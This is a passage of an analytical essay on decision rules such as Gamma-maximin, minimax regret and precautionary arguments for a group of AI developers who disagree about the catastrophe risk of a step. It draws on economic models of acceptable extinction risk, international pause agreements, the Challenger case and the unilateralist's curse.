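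The standard independence axiom says that mixing two options with any third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one you prefer or whether you are indifferent between them. A preference for hedging violates this axiom. Suppose you are indifferent between bets on black and red from the unknown urn, and you mix each half and half with the bet on red. Mixing red with red still gives you a bet on red, with lowest expected winnings of $30, while mixing black with red gives you a hedge with expected winnings of $50, so you now prefer the second mixture.

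Certainty independence keeps the independence axiom only where hedging is impossible. For any α strictly between 0 and 1, and any h that is worth the same in every state, such as a fixed sum of money, f is better than g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h is better than αg + (1 − α)h. Uncertainty aversion means that if you are indifferent between f and g, any mixture of them is at least as good as either one, so you can like hedging or be indifferent to it, but you can't dislike it.

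Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy all these axioms exactly when she chooses as if she were applying Gamma-maximin with some utility function and credal set. The credal set is unique, and the utility function is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

The theorem doesn't require the five developers to include E's estimate, however. A group that maximises expected value using the median estimate of 1% satisfies every axiom, because its credal set has one member. So does a group that uses the range from 0.1% to 2%, leaves E out and goes ahead. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, say explicitly that the set in the theorem comes from a person's preferences and needn't match any probabilities that someone else gives her. The axioms support only the form of the rule, so the reason for including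 E's 20% has to come from somewhere else, such as Elkin's principle.

A common objection to gamma-maximin is that it seems absurdly cautious. If you know nothing about the unknown urn, your probabilities of black might run from 0 to 100%. The rule then ranks a bet on black from that urn below a bet on black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones. Hill points out that you could avoid this by using a narrower range, such as 40% to 60%. But a group that has promised to count every credible developer can't narrow the range without breaking its promise.

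Narrowing the range raises another problem because a credal set can reflect taste as well as belief. Hill describes a result that when two people have the same utility function, one is more averse to uncertainty exactly when her set contains the other's. If the group dropped E, an outsider couldn't tell whether it had found E's evidence weak or was willing to bear more uncertainty. Hill worries about this for public decisions, where experts are supposed to provide the facts and society the values.

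### Proof that the pessimist decides

For the five developers' step, Gamma-maximin and the deferral rule give the same answer. This holds for any credal set, as long as there are only two options, the developers assign the same values to the outcomes, and the value of holding back doesn't depend on the probability they disagree about.

Holding back is worth h, a success s and a catastrophe c, so going ahead is worth (1 − p)s + pc under a catastrophe estimate p. This value falls as p rises, because a catastrophe is worth less than a success, so it is lowest at the highest estimate in the credal set, p_max. Holding back is worth h under every estimate in the set. Gamma-maximin therefore favours going ahead exactly when going ahead is worth more than h at p_max, which is when p_max is below the risk threshold, (s − h)/(s − c). The deferral rule gives the same verdict unless p_max equals the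 threshold, in which case Gamma-maximin permits either option and the deferral rule holds back.

In the example, the lowest expected value of going ahead is E's −17, so the group holds back. If E lowered the estimate to 2.9%, the lowest expected value would be +0.1 and the group would go ahead.

The condition on p_max also means that every developer expects going ahead to be better, so the deferral rule requires unanimity, with holding back as the default. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues derive Gamma-maximin from much the same idea. They start with the preferences a person could justify to others, which in their model are those that hold under every member of the credal set. Because these preferences leave many pairs of options unranked, they add an axiom called Default to Certainty. Under this axiom, the person should choose a certain option over an uncertain one unless the uncertain one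 is at least as good under every member of the set. Together with some standard axioms and the requirement that her choices never go against a preference she could justify, this implies that she must use Gamma-maximin.

Default to Certainty is a slightly stronger form of an axiom they call Caution, which they themselves describe as extreme. It also requires an option that is certain, meaning that nobody disputes its value. Holding back qualifies only if the developers agree about what will happen when they wait.

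### When the equivalence fails

Adding a third option doesn't by itself stop the most pessimistic developer from deciding for the group. Suppose the five developers could also make the limited release from the previous section, which has an expected value of 1 − 19.6p. A higher p lowers the expected value of both going ahead and the limited release, and doesn't affect holding back. E's estimate therefore gives the lowest expected value for every option, and Gamma-maximin picks whatever E would pick. At 20%, that is holding back. If E's estimate were 4%, going ahead would be worth −1 to E and the limited release about +0.2, so the group would make the limited release. In general, if one member of the credal set gives every option its lowest expected value, the group chooses the option with the highest expected value under that member.

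If developers value the outcomes differently, the one who blocks a step may not be the one with the highest catastrophe estimate. Suppose D still puts the risk at 2% but values catastrophe at −997 instead of −97. Going ahead is then worth 3 − 1,000 × 0.02 = −17 to D, the same as it is worth to E, whose risk estimate is ten times higher. D would block the step even if E approved of it. With two options, the group still goes ahead only if every developer expects a gain. With more options, the group would also have to decide how to compare different developers' units of value, and the theory doesn't provide a way to do so.

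The most interesting failures happen when developers disagree about which option is dangerous. Suppose two other developers, again called A and B, face a different step and care only about avoiding a catastrophe. They can go ahead, make a staged release that starts with a small group of users, or hold back. A thinks the model itself is the danger. B is more worried that a careless rival will get there first if they wait. They estimate the probability of catastrophe under each option as follows.

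| Option | A's estimate | B's estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| Staged release | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Hold back | 1% | 15% | 15% |

Gamma-maximin picks the staged release because its worst case is the least bad. Yet developer A would rather hold back, and developer B would rather go ahead. Neither is the more pessimistic developer overall, since A is more pessimistic about going ahead and B about holding back.

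If staging weren't possible, Gamma-maximin would compare A's 20% for going ahead with B's 15% for holding back, and the group would hold back. If B had said 25%, the group would go ahead over A's objection. So the equivalence can fail even with two options if the developers disagree about how dangerous it is to hold back.

Averaging A's and B's estimates doesn't make staging the safest option either. If A's estimates get a weight of w and B's get 1 − w, the probability of catastrophe is (1 + 19w)% for going ahead, (9 + w)% for staging and (15 − 14w)% for holding back. Staging is safer than going ahead only if w is above 4/9 (about 0.44), and safer than holding back only if w is below 0.4. No weight satisfies both conditions, so at least one of the other two options is always safer than staging.

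I think this argument against staging is weaker for a group than for one person. Staging is both developers' second choice, and committees often settle on an option that nobody ranks first. If the group can't justify any particular w, it may reasonably care more about avoiding A's 20% and B's 15% than about choosing an option that is best for some w.

### Leaving an irreversible step to chance

Drawing lots could give the group a slightly better result than staging. Suppose the group goes ahead with probability 14/33, or about 42%, and otherwise holds back. By A's estimates, the probability of catastrophe is (14/33) × 20% + (19/33) × 1%, or about 9.1%. By B's, it is (14/33) × 1% + (19/33) × 15%, which is the same. No other lottery between these two options has a lower worst case, because a higher chance of going ahead raises A's figure and a lower chance raises B's.

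B would still prefer staging to this lottery, because B puts the probability of catastrophe at 9% with staging and 9.06% with the lottery. But if the chance of going ahead is 45%, the lottery's probability of catastrophe is 9.55% by A's estimates and 8.7% by B's, so both developers prefer it to staging. If they refuse to draw lots, each accepts a higher risk by their own estimate, by 0.45 percentage points for A and 0.3 for B, which isn't trivial when a catastrophe could kill everyone.

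But whether the lottery helps depends on when the group looks at the worst case. Gilboa and Schmeidler define mixtures state by state, so the group first averages over the draw and then looks for the least favourable member of the credal set, which gives the lottery's 9.1%. The group could instead work out the worst case after each draw, which is 20% if it has to go ahead and 15% if it has to hold back. The average over the draw is then about 17.1%, far worse than staging.

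The second calculation describes the group's position after it has drawn lots. If the draw selects going ahead and the group applies Gamma-maximin again to the same three options, it will want to switch to the staged release. The lottery is as good as it looked beforehand only if the group can bind itself to the result. For an irreversible step, this means committing to an action that A gives a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, while an option that A considers safer is still available.

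In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, the economist Truman Bewley (2002) accepts the standard axioms about lotteries partly because expected values come close to actual results when the odds are known and people repeat the lottery often. With an irreversible step, the odds are disputed and there may be no second try. This removes one of the better reasons for trusting expected values, though it doesn't make them meaningless for a single decision.

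The lottery's advantage is also fragile. If A put the risk of staging at 9% instead of 10%, staging's worst case would be 9%, which would beat every lottery. Nobody's catastrophe estimates are accurate to a percentage point, so a group has good reason to ignore the lottery and choose among the three options. It can still use Gamma-maximin. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren showed in 2000 that axioms about preferences between options without lotteries can also support the rule.

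### What other rules recommend

Several other rules use the same credal set. One permits any E-admissible option. Maximality is more permissive, since it excludes an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value under every probability distribution in the set. In Troffaes's version, the group first discards any option if an alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

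Under minimax regret, the group chooses the option whose worst regret is smallest. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) defines an option's worst regret as the largest expected gain, under any member of the set, from switching to another option. Under Bewley's rule, the group keeps the status quo unless an alternative has a higher expected value under every member.

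| Rule | Five developers, two options | Two developers, three options |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | Hold back | Staged release |
| E-admissibility | Either option | Go ahead or hold back |
| Maximality | Either option | Any of the three |
| Minimax regret | Hold back | Staged release |
| Bewley's rule, if holding back is the status quo | Hold back | Hold back |

E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two options. For the five developers, both rules permit either option, because A to D favour going ahead and E doesn't. With three options, the rules can disagree. Staging is maximal because A prefers it to going ahead and B prefers it to holding back, so neither alternative beats it on both developers' estimates. But it isn't E-admissible, even if the group adds every mixture of the two views to the credal set.

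Troffaes has a simpler example of the same thing. A coin has a probability of heads somewhere between 28% and 70%. One option pays 2.35 whatever happens. A second pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, a third pays 4 on heads only, and a fourth pays 4 on tails only. Gamma-maximin picks the fixed 2.35, because the highest minimum expected value among the other options is 2.28, for the second. Yet whatever the probability of heads, at least one of the bets has an expected value of 2.4 or more. Choosing the fourth option with probability 20% and the second with probability 80% even gives an average payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands. Troffaes suggests that the fixed payment perhaps shouldn't be considered optimal for this reason.

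The objection applies only if you can use the lottery. According to Jansen and colleagues, the statistician Peter Walley, who developed maximality, showed that it selects the same options as E-admissibility if lotteries are available and the credal set includes the mixtures of its members. A group that won't draw lots over a catastrophe can therefore keep the staged release without inconsistency, but it has to stop requiring E-admissibility.

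Neither rule helps the developers much in a dispute, because both tend to permit several options when the credal set is wide, and fewer as it narrows. Gamma-maximin usually picks a single option even under complete ignorance. Hill explains the trade-off in terms of two axioms of ordinary expected utility. Gamma-maximin ranks every pair of options but gives up the sure-thing principle, which says that a preference between two options shouldn't depend on results they share. A unanimity rule keeps the principle but leaves some pairs unranked. Gamma-maximin's choice is always maximal, so a group could start with maximality and use Gamma-maximin only to choose among the options that remain.

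Minimax regret gives the same answer as Gamma-maximin in both examples, but for different reasons. In the five-developer case, going ahead has a worst regret of 17, by E's estimate, and holding back has a worst regret of 2.9, by A's. The most optimistic developer therefore matters as much as the most pessimistic one. With two options and a fixed value for holding back, the group goes ahead if the midpoint between the highest and lowest estimates is below the risk threshold. If E's estimate were 5%, the midpoint would be 2.55%, so a group using minimax regret would go ahead, while one using the deferral rule would still hold back.

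In the three-option case, the worst regret is 19 percentage points for going ahead, 14 for holding back and 9 for staging. Suppose the group loses the option of going ahead, which it wasn't going to choose anyway. The worst regret for staging is still 9 points, by A's estimates, but for holding back it drops to 6, because B can now compare holding back only with staging. Under minimax regret, the group therefore switches from staging to holding back. Under Gamma-maximin it would keep the staged release, because removing one option doesn't change another's worst case. This is a serious weakness of minimax regret for a group whose members can argue about which options to consider.

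What Bewley's rule recommends depends on which option counts as the status quo. If the status quo is holding back, the rule is the same as the deferral rule in the five-developer case. In the three-option case, A and B's estimates keep the group at the status quo, whether that is holding back, going ahead, or a staged release already under way. B's estimates alone are enough to keep the group going ahead, since B thinks both alternatives are more dangerous.

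For Bewley, rejecting a new alternative means carrying on with previous plans, which suggests that holding back isn't always the status quo. A company that has scheduled a release for Tuesday would depart from its plans by cancelling it. If the five developers treated a planned step as the status quo, they would stop only if all of them put the risk above 3%, so the most optimistic developer would decide. Bewley claims only that favouring the status quo is consistent with rationality, not that rationality requires it. A group that adopts his rule should agree on what the status quo is before anyone announces an estimate.

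## The precautionary argument for deferring

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms don't require the five developers to count E's 20%, and they don't explain why a group should care more about an option's worst expected value than about its average. The precautionary argument tries to justify both. It has five premises:

1. The possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible.
2. The most pessimistic developer's estimate is credible.
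3. Nothing justifies giving the credible estimates any particular weights.
4. Holding back has an acceptable worst case.
5. When the first four premises are true, the group should choose the option whose worst expected value is highest.

If all five are true, the group should follow Gamma-maximin, which for the five developers means deferring to E.

Stephen Gardiner made a similar argument in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He borrowed three conditions from John Rawls, who thought that people may reasonably choose the option with the best worst outcome when they have little reliable information about probabilities, care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, to rule out invented disasters. The five premises include nothing like the second condition, about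 caring little for further gains. This is a weakness, because a group that expects enormous benefits from a step gives up more by waiting.

### Harm that cannot be undone

If the group goes ahead and E is right, no later decision will help, whereas if it holds back and A is right, it can still go ahead next year. This is a reason to wait even for a group that doesn't defer to anybody. Suppose the group gives E a weight of only 5% and splits the rest equally among the others. Going ahead now then has an expected value of about +1.1. If a year of research would reveal whose estimate is right, and no value is lost by waiting, the group could wait and then go ahead unless E turned out to be right. That plan has an expected value of about +2.0. But this reason to wait disappears if nobody expects to know more in a year.

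A second reason to defer is the size of the harm. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price wrote the essay, which grew out of a preprint with Matthew Connolly, in response to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering.

Ordinary expected value already follows this principle. A worse catastrophe lowers the risk threshold, as in the first section, so every developer's estimate, including the median, counts for more. If the group lowers its threshold because extinction is so bad, and then uses the highest estimate for the same reason, it counts the badness of extinction twice. The size of the harm can support using the highest estimate only if the group has no good way to combine the estimates, which is the third premise.

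Price also suggests using the rate of serious airline accidents as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one in 10 million flights. A's 0.1%, the lowest estimate in the group, is 10,000 times higher, so by this standard the five developers would hold back whichever estimate they used. However, the standard doesn't include what they would gain by going ahead.

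### The Challenger warning

The second premise requires the pessimist's estimate to meet some test of credibility, such as the demand for reasons discussed earlier. Price uses the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 as an example of decision-makers ignoring a credible warning. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had warned managers six months earlier that the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, could fail and kill people. The day before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours against going ahead. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and one asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers, the launch went ahead, and all seven crew members died.

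NASA's management told the commission investigating the Challenger accident that it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman surveyed engineers, who put the risk at about one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' more pessimistic estimate was much closer.

Price concludes from cases like this that bringing unwelcome news doesn't make someone less of an expert, and that people with an interest in going ahead will often attack whoever brings it. Both points apply here, since A, B, C and D would profit from the step that E opposes.

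But the engineers were credible for reasons that may not apply to E. As Price acknowledges, they had designed the system whose failure they predicted. They could also name the part that would fail and the weather that would cause it, and five of them agreed. NASA would have had good reason to listen to them even if they had never given a number. *Challenger* therefore supports deferring to people who know how a particular thing could fail, who may not be the people with the highest estimate. The case is also famous because the warning was right, whereas launches that went well after an engineer objected get little attention.

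Price argues more generally that when one kind of error does more harm than the other, the burdens of proof should be unequal too. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. For AI, he concludes, anyone who wants to set aside a warning of extinction must meet a much higher standard of proof than the person giving it. This is convincing as long as false alarms do little harm. The hospital can tolerate them because each one leads only to a few unneeded tests. If it had to close for a year after every false alarm, its doctors would want better evidence before raising one.

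The standard objection to acting on unlikely disasters is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no evidence threatens a harm so large that even a tiny probability of it seems to justify handing over your wallet. Price replies that decision-makers must consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. The first reply is sound. The second works for headline figures of 10 or 20%, but the risk of a single step may be much lower, like the 0.26% in the first section. If the catastrophe would be extinction, 0.26% is still far too high to dismiss as a mugging, but it doesn't settle whether to go ahead.

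### Refusing to assign weights

The best support for the third premise is that equal weights, the obvious choice, are arbitrary. With equal weights, the five developers' mean is 4.72%, above the 3% threshold, so the group holds back. If five new companies joined and each repeated C's figure of 1%, the mean would fall to 2.86% and the group would go ahead, even if the newcomers had only read C's report and added no new evidence. Track records can't supply better weights, for the reasons given earlier.

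However, refusing to assign weights isn't neutral if the group then uses Gamma-maximin, because it makes the same choice as it would if it gave E all the weight. The others act as though E's estimate deserved a weight of at least 11%, the point at which the weighted average reaches 3%, even if they don't believe E. If A to D all think that 11% is far too high, they make a choice that none of them can justify by their own view of E.

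A defender can reply that the rule treats the developers equally because any of them could block a step. E is the most worried today, but B may be next month. Similarly, when a jury must be unanimous to convict, nobody says that a lone holdout has all the votes. This is a fair answer if the most worried developer changes from step to step. If it is always E, the others have an equal right to block steps but never use it. Even if it does change, the rule treats people equally but favors holding back over going ahead. A group could also refuse to assign weights and choose the option with the highest *best* expected value, which would let A decide.

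The argument also needs a very strong premise. Being unable to justify an exact weight for E isn't enough, because a rough range might settle the matter. Suppose the developers agree that E deserves a weight between 1% and 10%, with the rest shared equally, and apply Gamma-maximin to all the weighted averages in that range. The highest is 2.81%, so under that rule they should go ahead. The rule leads to deferring to E only if the group can't rule out weights above 11%. That may be true of real developers, given how little evidence they have, but they would need to argue for it.

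### What the group gives up by waiting

The fourth premise is the weakest. Holding back was worth zero in the original example, but waiting can deprive the group, and everyone else, of the benefits of the technology.

Economists have tried to calculate how much extinction risk those benefits could justify. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In an example that The Digital Speaker's *AI* summarises, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% annual risk of catastrophe. After 40 years, incomes are about 50 times higher, and there is a one-in-three chance that the catastrophe has happened. In Jones's model, people might accept this gamble, depending on how quickly extra income loses its value to them.

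In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider a benevolent planner choosing between two futures. In the first, there is no AI takeover and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the second, AI runs the economy, which grows much faster, but there is a chance of immediate extinction. If W₀ is the value of the first future, W_A is the value of the second if extinction is avoided, and extinction is worth zero, the planner is indifferent when the probability of extinction is 1 − W₀/W_A. This is the formula for the risk threshold with c set to zero.

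The acceptable risk depends most on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. At θ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. Above 1, utility has a ceiling. At θ = 2, for example, someone consuming 100 times the subsistence level already has 99% of the maximum utility, so no amount of wealth could justify more than a 1% risk of losing everything. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept, assuming AI-driven growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3% a year. The last column shows which of the five developers would go ahead if the group used that figure as its threshold.

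| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable extinction risk | Developers who would go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | All five |
| 1 | 45% | All five |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | A |
| 2 | 0.001% | None |

(The paper's text gives the third figure as 0.0028%, but its table gives 0.0028, or 0.28%.) Deferring to E leads to the same decision as using the median estimate in all four rows. The developers' disagreement about probability matters much less here than the choice between θ = 1 and θ = 1.5. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour find them, but warn that nobody knows whether a person's attitude to consumption is a good guide to how much extinction risk humanity should take.

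The table also shows when Gardiner's second condition holds. If θ is well above 1, people who are already rich have little to gain from becoming vastly richer, so they lose little by being cautious. If θ is 1 or less, they have a great deal to gain, and Gardiner's principle doesn't apply.

Both models mainly compare having advanced AI with doing without it, but a group that holds back can go ahead later. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post on Jones's paper, Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses. He reported an error in the code in August 2025, and in the corrected version some pause is optimal for certain parameter values.

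Even a short delay looks much worse if AI could prevent deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for people who are already alive. In his simplest model, which looks only at life expectancy, the acceptable risk is as high as 97%. His analysis leaves out everyone not yet born, for whom a delay of a few years matters far less than extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. But even Bostrom's strategy often includes a brief pause before full deployment, so it doesn't support going ahead with every step.

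About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would be roughly as bad for living people as a 0.75% risk of killing everyone. The delay is therefore worth it if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. E could easily believe in a reduction of that size, since it is less than a twenty-fifth of E's 20% estimate, but A can't, because A's estimate is only 0.1%.

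### Developers outside the group

Waiting is also dangerous if somebody else takes the step. Anthropic's offer to pause if its rivals verifiably do the same is meant to avoid this, but a group that agrees to pause can rarely include everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting development for decades, but concedes that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree.

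*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At the start, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and copying gets harder as the gap closes. A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for about 12 months, not six. The model's main inputs, including a 75% probability of catastrophe if a single leading country develops AI at full speed, come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The probabilities below are therefore useful for comparing policies, not as forecasts.

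| Policy | Catastrophe probability if the first country to finish ends the danger | If the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and uses all its computing power to serve customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader slows down to stay under a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
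| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

Holding back alone can thus be much safer than racing, provided the leader uses the time for safety research. The risk ceiling does worse than the race because it slows the leader and lets the follower catch up near the end, when the models are most dangerous. "Hold back" is therefore too vague for a group of developers to treat as one option with one worst case, so they would have to agree on what to do while they wait.

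How much a pause helps also depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. In Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the risk ceiling allows without any safety research. Reducing the danger to the ceiling takes at least 17 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. The leader has 30 months before a rival becomes a threat, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the model assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. At the assumed productivity, one policy that meets both leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

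An agreement with the outsiders would help, but it becomes harder to maintain over time. In Gan's model of agreements, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a follower who cheats could catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause but in under six months two years later. Each side then has less time to notice cheating and respond. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. Halving those costs extends this to about 32 months. A group that holds back until E is satisfied may need longer than the agreement lasts.

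### A 5% risk from holding back

If both options are dangerous, a precautionary rule may forbid both. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection in *Precautions & nature*, arguing that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent. Suppose the five developers forbid any option that a credible member thinks has more than a 3% chance of catastrophe, and all five think holding back carries a 5% risk. The rule then forbids going ahead, because E puts the risk at 20%, and also forbids holding back, because of the 5% risk. Gamma-maximin avoids this problem because it compares the options and always allows at least one, but the comparison depends on what the 5% refers to.

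Holding back is now worth −97 × 0.05 = −4.85. If going ahead would remove the outside danger, perhaps because the group's system could defend against a rival's, the threshold rises to the 7.85% calculated in the first section. If the rival is just as dangerous whatever the group does, going ahead adds the step's own risk, p, to the existing 5%. Assuming the two risks are independent, the total probability of catastrophe is 0.05 + 0.95p, and going ahead is worth −2 − 95p. That is greater than −4.85 only if p is below 3%, the same threshold as before.

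| Estimate the group uses | Holding back is safe | 5% risk that going ahead removes | 5% risk either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 1% | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Mean, 4.72% | Hold back | Go ahead | Hold back |
| Highest, 20% | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| Highest, if E's estimate were 6% | Hold back | Go ahead | Hold back |

The 5% risk reverses the verdict for a group that uses the mean, but only if going ahead removes that risk. A group that follows Gamma-maximin still holds back, because E's value of −17 for going ahead is worse than the −4.85 for holding back. It would go ahead over E's objection only if some developer put the risk of holding back above about 17.5%, in which case that developer would be the pessimist whose estimate decides.

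The argument that "if we don't do it, someone else will" is therefore incomplete. It supports going ahead only if the group's step would make the other developer less dangerous. In Gan's model, the leader's progress also speeds up the follower, so a step could make the outside danger worse. For the first column of results, Gan explicitly assumes that whoever finishes first ends the danger from the other country. Developers who use the argument should have to explain how their step would stop anybody else.

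### Judging an option by its worst expected value

Even if the first four premises are true, the group still needs a reason to judge options by their worst expected value. The best-known objection to such rules is in the economist John Harsanyi's 1975 reply to Rawls. He imagined someone with a bad job in New York who is offered a much better one in Chicago but would have to fly there. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires them to stay in New York, however small the risk.

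Gamma-maximin usually gives the sensible answer. Suppose staying is worth 0, the new job +1 and death −9,999, so that the flight is worth taking if the chance of a crash is below one in 10,000. If the credible estimates run from one in 10 million to one in a million, the rule recommends the flight. But if one of five advisers says one in 1,000, it recommends staying, even if the other four say one in 10 million. Harsanyi thought it irrational to let a very unlikely outcome control a decision, and the same objection applies to a very unlikely estimate. A defender of Gamma-maximin has to reply that the group can't tell whether the estimate is unlikely, so the argument again depends on the third premise. Harsanyi would have rejected that premise, because he thought rational people always have at least subjective probabilities to work with.

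Martin Peterson, who holds that precaution should guide belief, proved in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) that no version of the principle can satisfy a set of conditions he considers reasonable for decisions that may be fatal. The most disputed is the Archimedean condition, which roughly requires that if an option's ordinary prospects get worse, some reduction in its risk of death can exactly make up for the loss. Someone who always prefers the option less likely to be fatal can't accept this, because for them any reduction in the risk of death more than makes up for any ordinary loss.

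Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objected to this condition, partly because death and ordinary losses may not be comparable at all. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that Boyer-Kassem hadn't questioned the logic of the proof. That is true, but defenders of precaution can accept the logic and reject the condition Boyer-Kassem disputes, since they only have to give up one of the proof's premises and can choose which. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, reports that philosophers remain divided about the result.

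The dispute matters less for Gamma-maximin, which allows exactly the trade-offs that the Archimedean condition requires. If all five developers put the step's risk at 1%, the rule favors taking the step for a possible gain of 3, even though holding back is safe. It is therefore not a precautionary principle of the kind Peterson's proof rules out. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves related results about how hard it is to combine precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Gamma-maximin avoids this difficulty too, but anyone who believes that no economic benefit can justify any added risk of extinction should reject it as too permissive.

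The fifth premise may also give the wrong reason for caution. Gamma-maximin expresses aversion to ambiguity, that is, to unknown probabilities. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that aversion to risk is a better foundation for the precautionary principle. In her theory, people can reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities exactly.

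Her theory would make all five developers more cautious without giving E's estimate special weight. One simple version squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. Going ahead is then worth −97 + 100(1 − p)², which is positive only if p is below about 1.5%, half the earlier threshold. D, at 2%, now wants to hold back as well as E. But a group that uses the median of 1% still goes ahead, and the median would be the same if E's estimate were any other figure above 1%.

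## One mistaken or alarmist estimator

Under the deferral rule, a single overestimate of risk can block a good step. The person who gave it may have made an honest mistake or may gain from the delay. Honest mistakes are common enough to cause trouble even when everyone in the group wants the same thing.

### Honest mistakes

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the spoiler case with a Norse myth. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promised to release the god Baldr if everything wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so he had to stay. Mathematically, the spoiler case is the unilateralist's curse with the sign reversed, because the lowest estimate of a step's value determines whether the step is taken, and that estimate tends to be too low.

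With the same errors as in the first section's example, a single judge wrongly blocks a step worth +1 about 15.9% of the time. The probability that at least one judge blocks it is 49.9% with four judges, about 58% with five, as in that example, and 82% with ten. The group would make fewer of these mistakes if its tallest member decided, an arbitrary rule that Bostrom and colleagues discuss as an example, because the probability would stay at 15.9% for a group of any size.

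The philosopher William MacAskill calls this problem the bureaucrat's curse in *EA and the current funding situation*, an essay about how effective altruists should handle a sudden increase in funding. He has seen people abandon plans because one person objected strongly and continuing felt irresponsible, even when they should have continued. If he is right, a group can fall into a spoiler case without adopting a rule that creates one. In *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, Davis (2020) applies the same reasoning to censorship. If any one of several reviewers can stop a blog post, the most worried reviewer decides whether it is published, however harmless the others think it is.

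Bostrom and colleagues' remedy is for the pessimist to reason as if her valuation were the lowest in the group. Her objection changes the outcome only if everyone else would go ahead, so before objecting she should ask what the step is likely to be worth given that all the others valued it more highly than she did. In one version of their model, the true values of steps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each of four people who could act alone should then do so only if her estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. By symmetry, each of four people who could block a step should do so only if her estimate is below −1. This lowers the probability that they block a step worth +1 from 49.9% to 8.8%, but it also lowers the probability that they block a step worth −1 from almost 100% to about 94%.

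Estimators of small probabilities are more likely to be wrong by some factor than by some number of percentage points, so it makes sense to measure their errors in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 too high. Subtracting 1.16 from the log-odds of E's 20% gives 7.2%, and E still objects. But the five developers' estimates are more scattered, with a standard deviation of about 2. If their errors are that large, the correction doubles, E's estimate falls to 2.4%, and E should let the step go ahead. Whether E should give way therefore depends on how noisy everyone's estimates are, which the developers can't measure without a track record.

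The correction also assumes that E's estimate is high because of bad luck. If E has seen a test result that the others haven't, their disagreement is weak evidence against E's estimate, and E should show them the result instead of quietly lowering the number. The group has to agree on whether members correct their estimates before reporting them. If the group uses the median, E has no reason to make this correction.

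Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the mathematics and agrees that people who could each block a project should raise their estimates of its benefit. He doubts that the curse matters much in practice, because institutions already catch many individual errors. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since the later stages of drug development exist to find side effects. That is also a reason not to give anyone a veto at the first stage. But Armstrong makes exceptions for rare disasters, under-regulated fields and new technologies, and considers future AI an example of all three.

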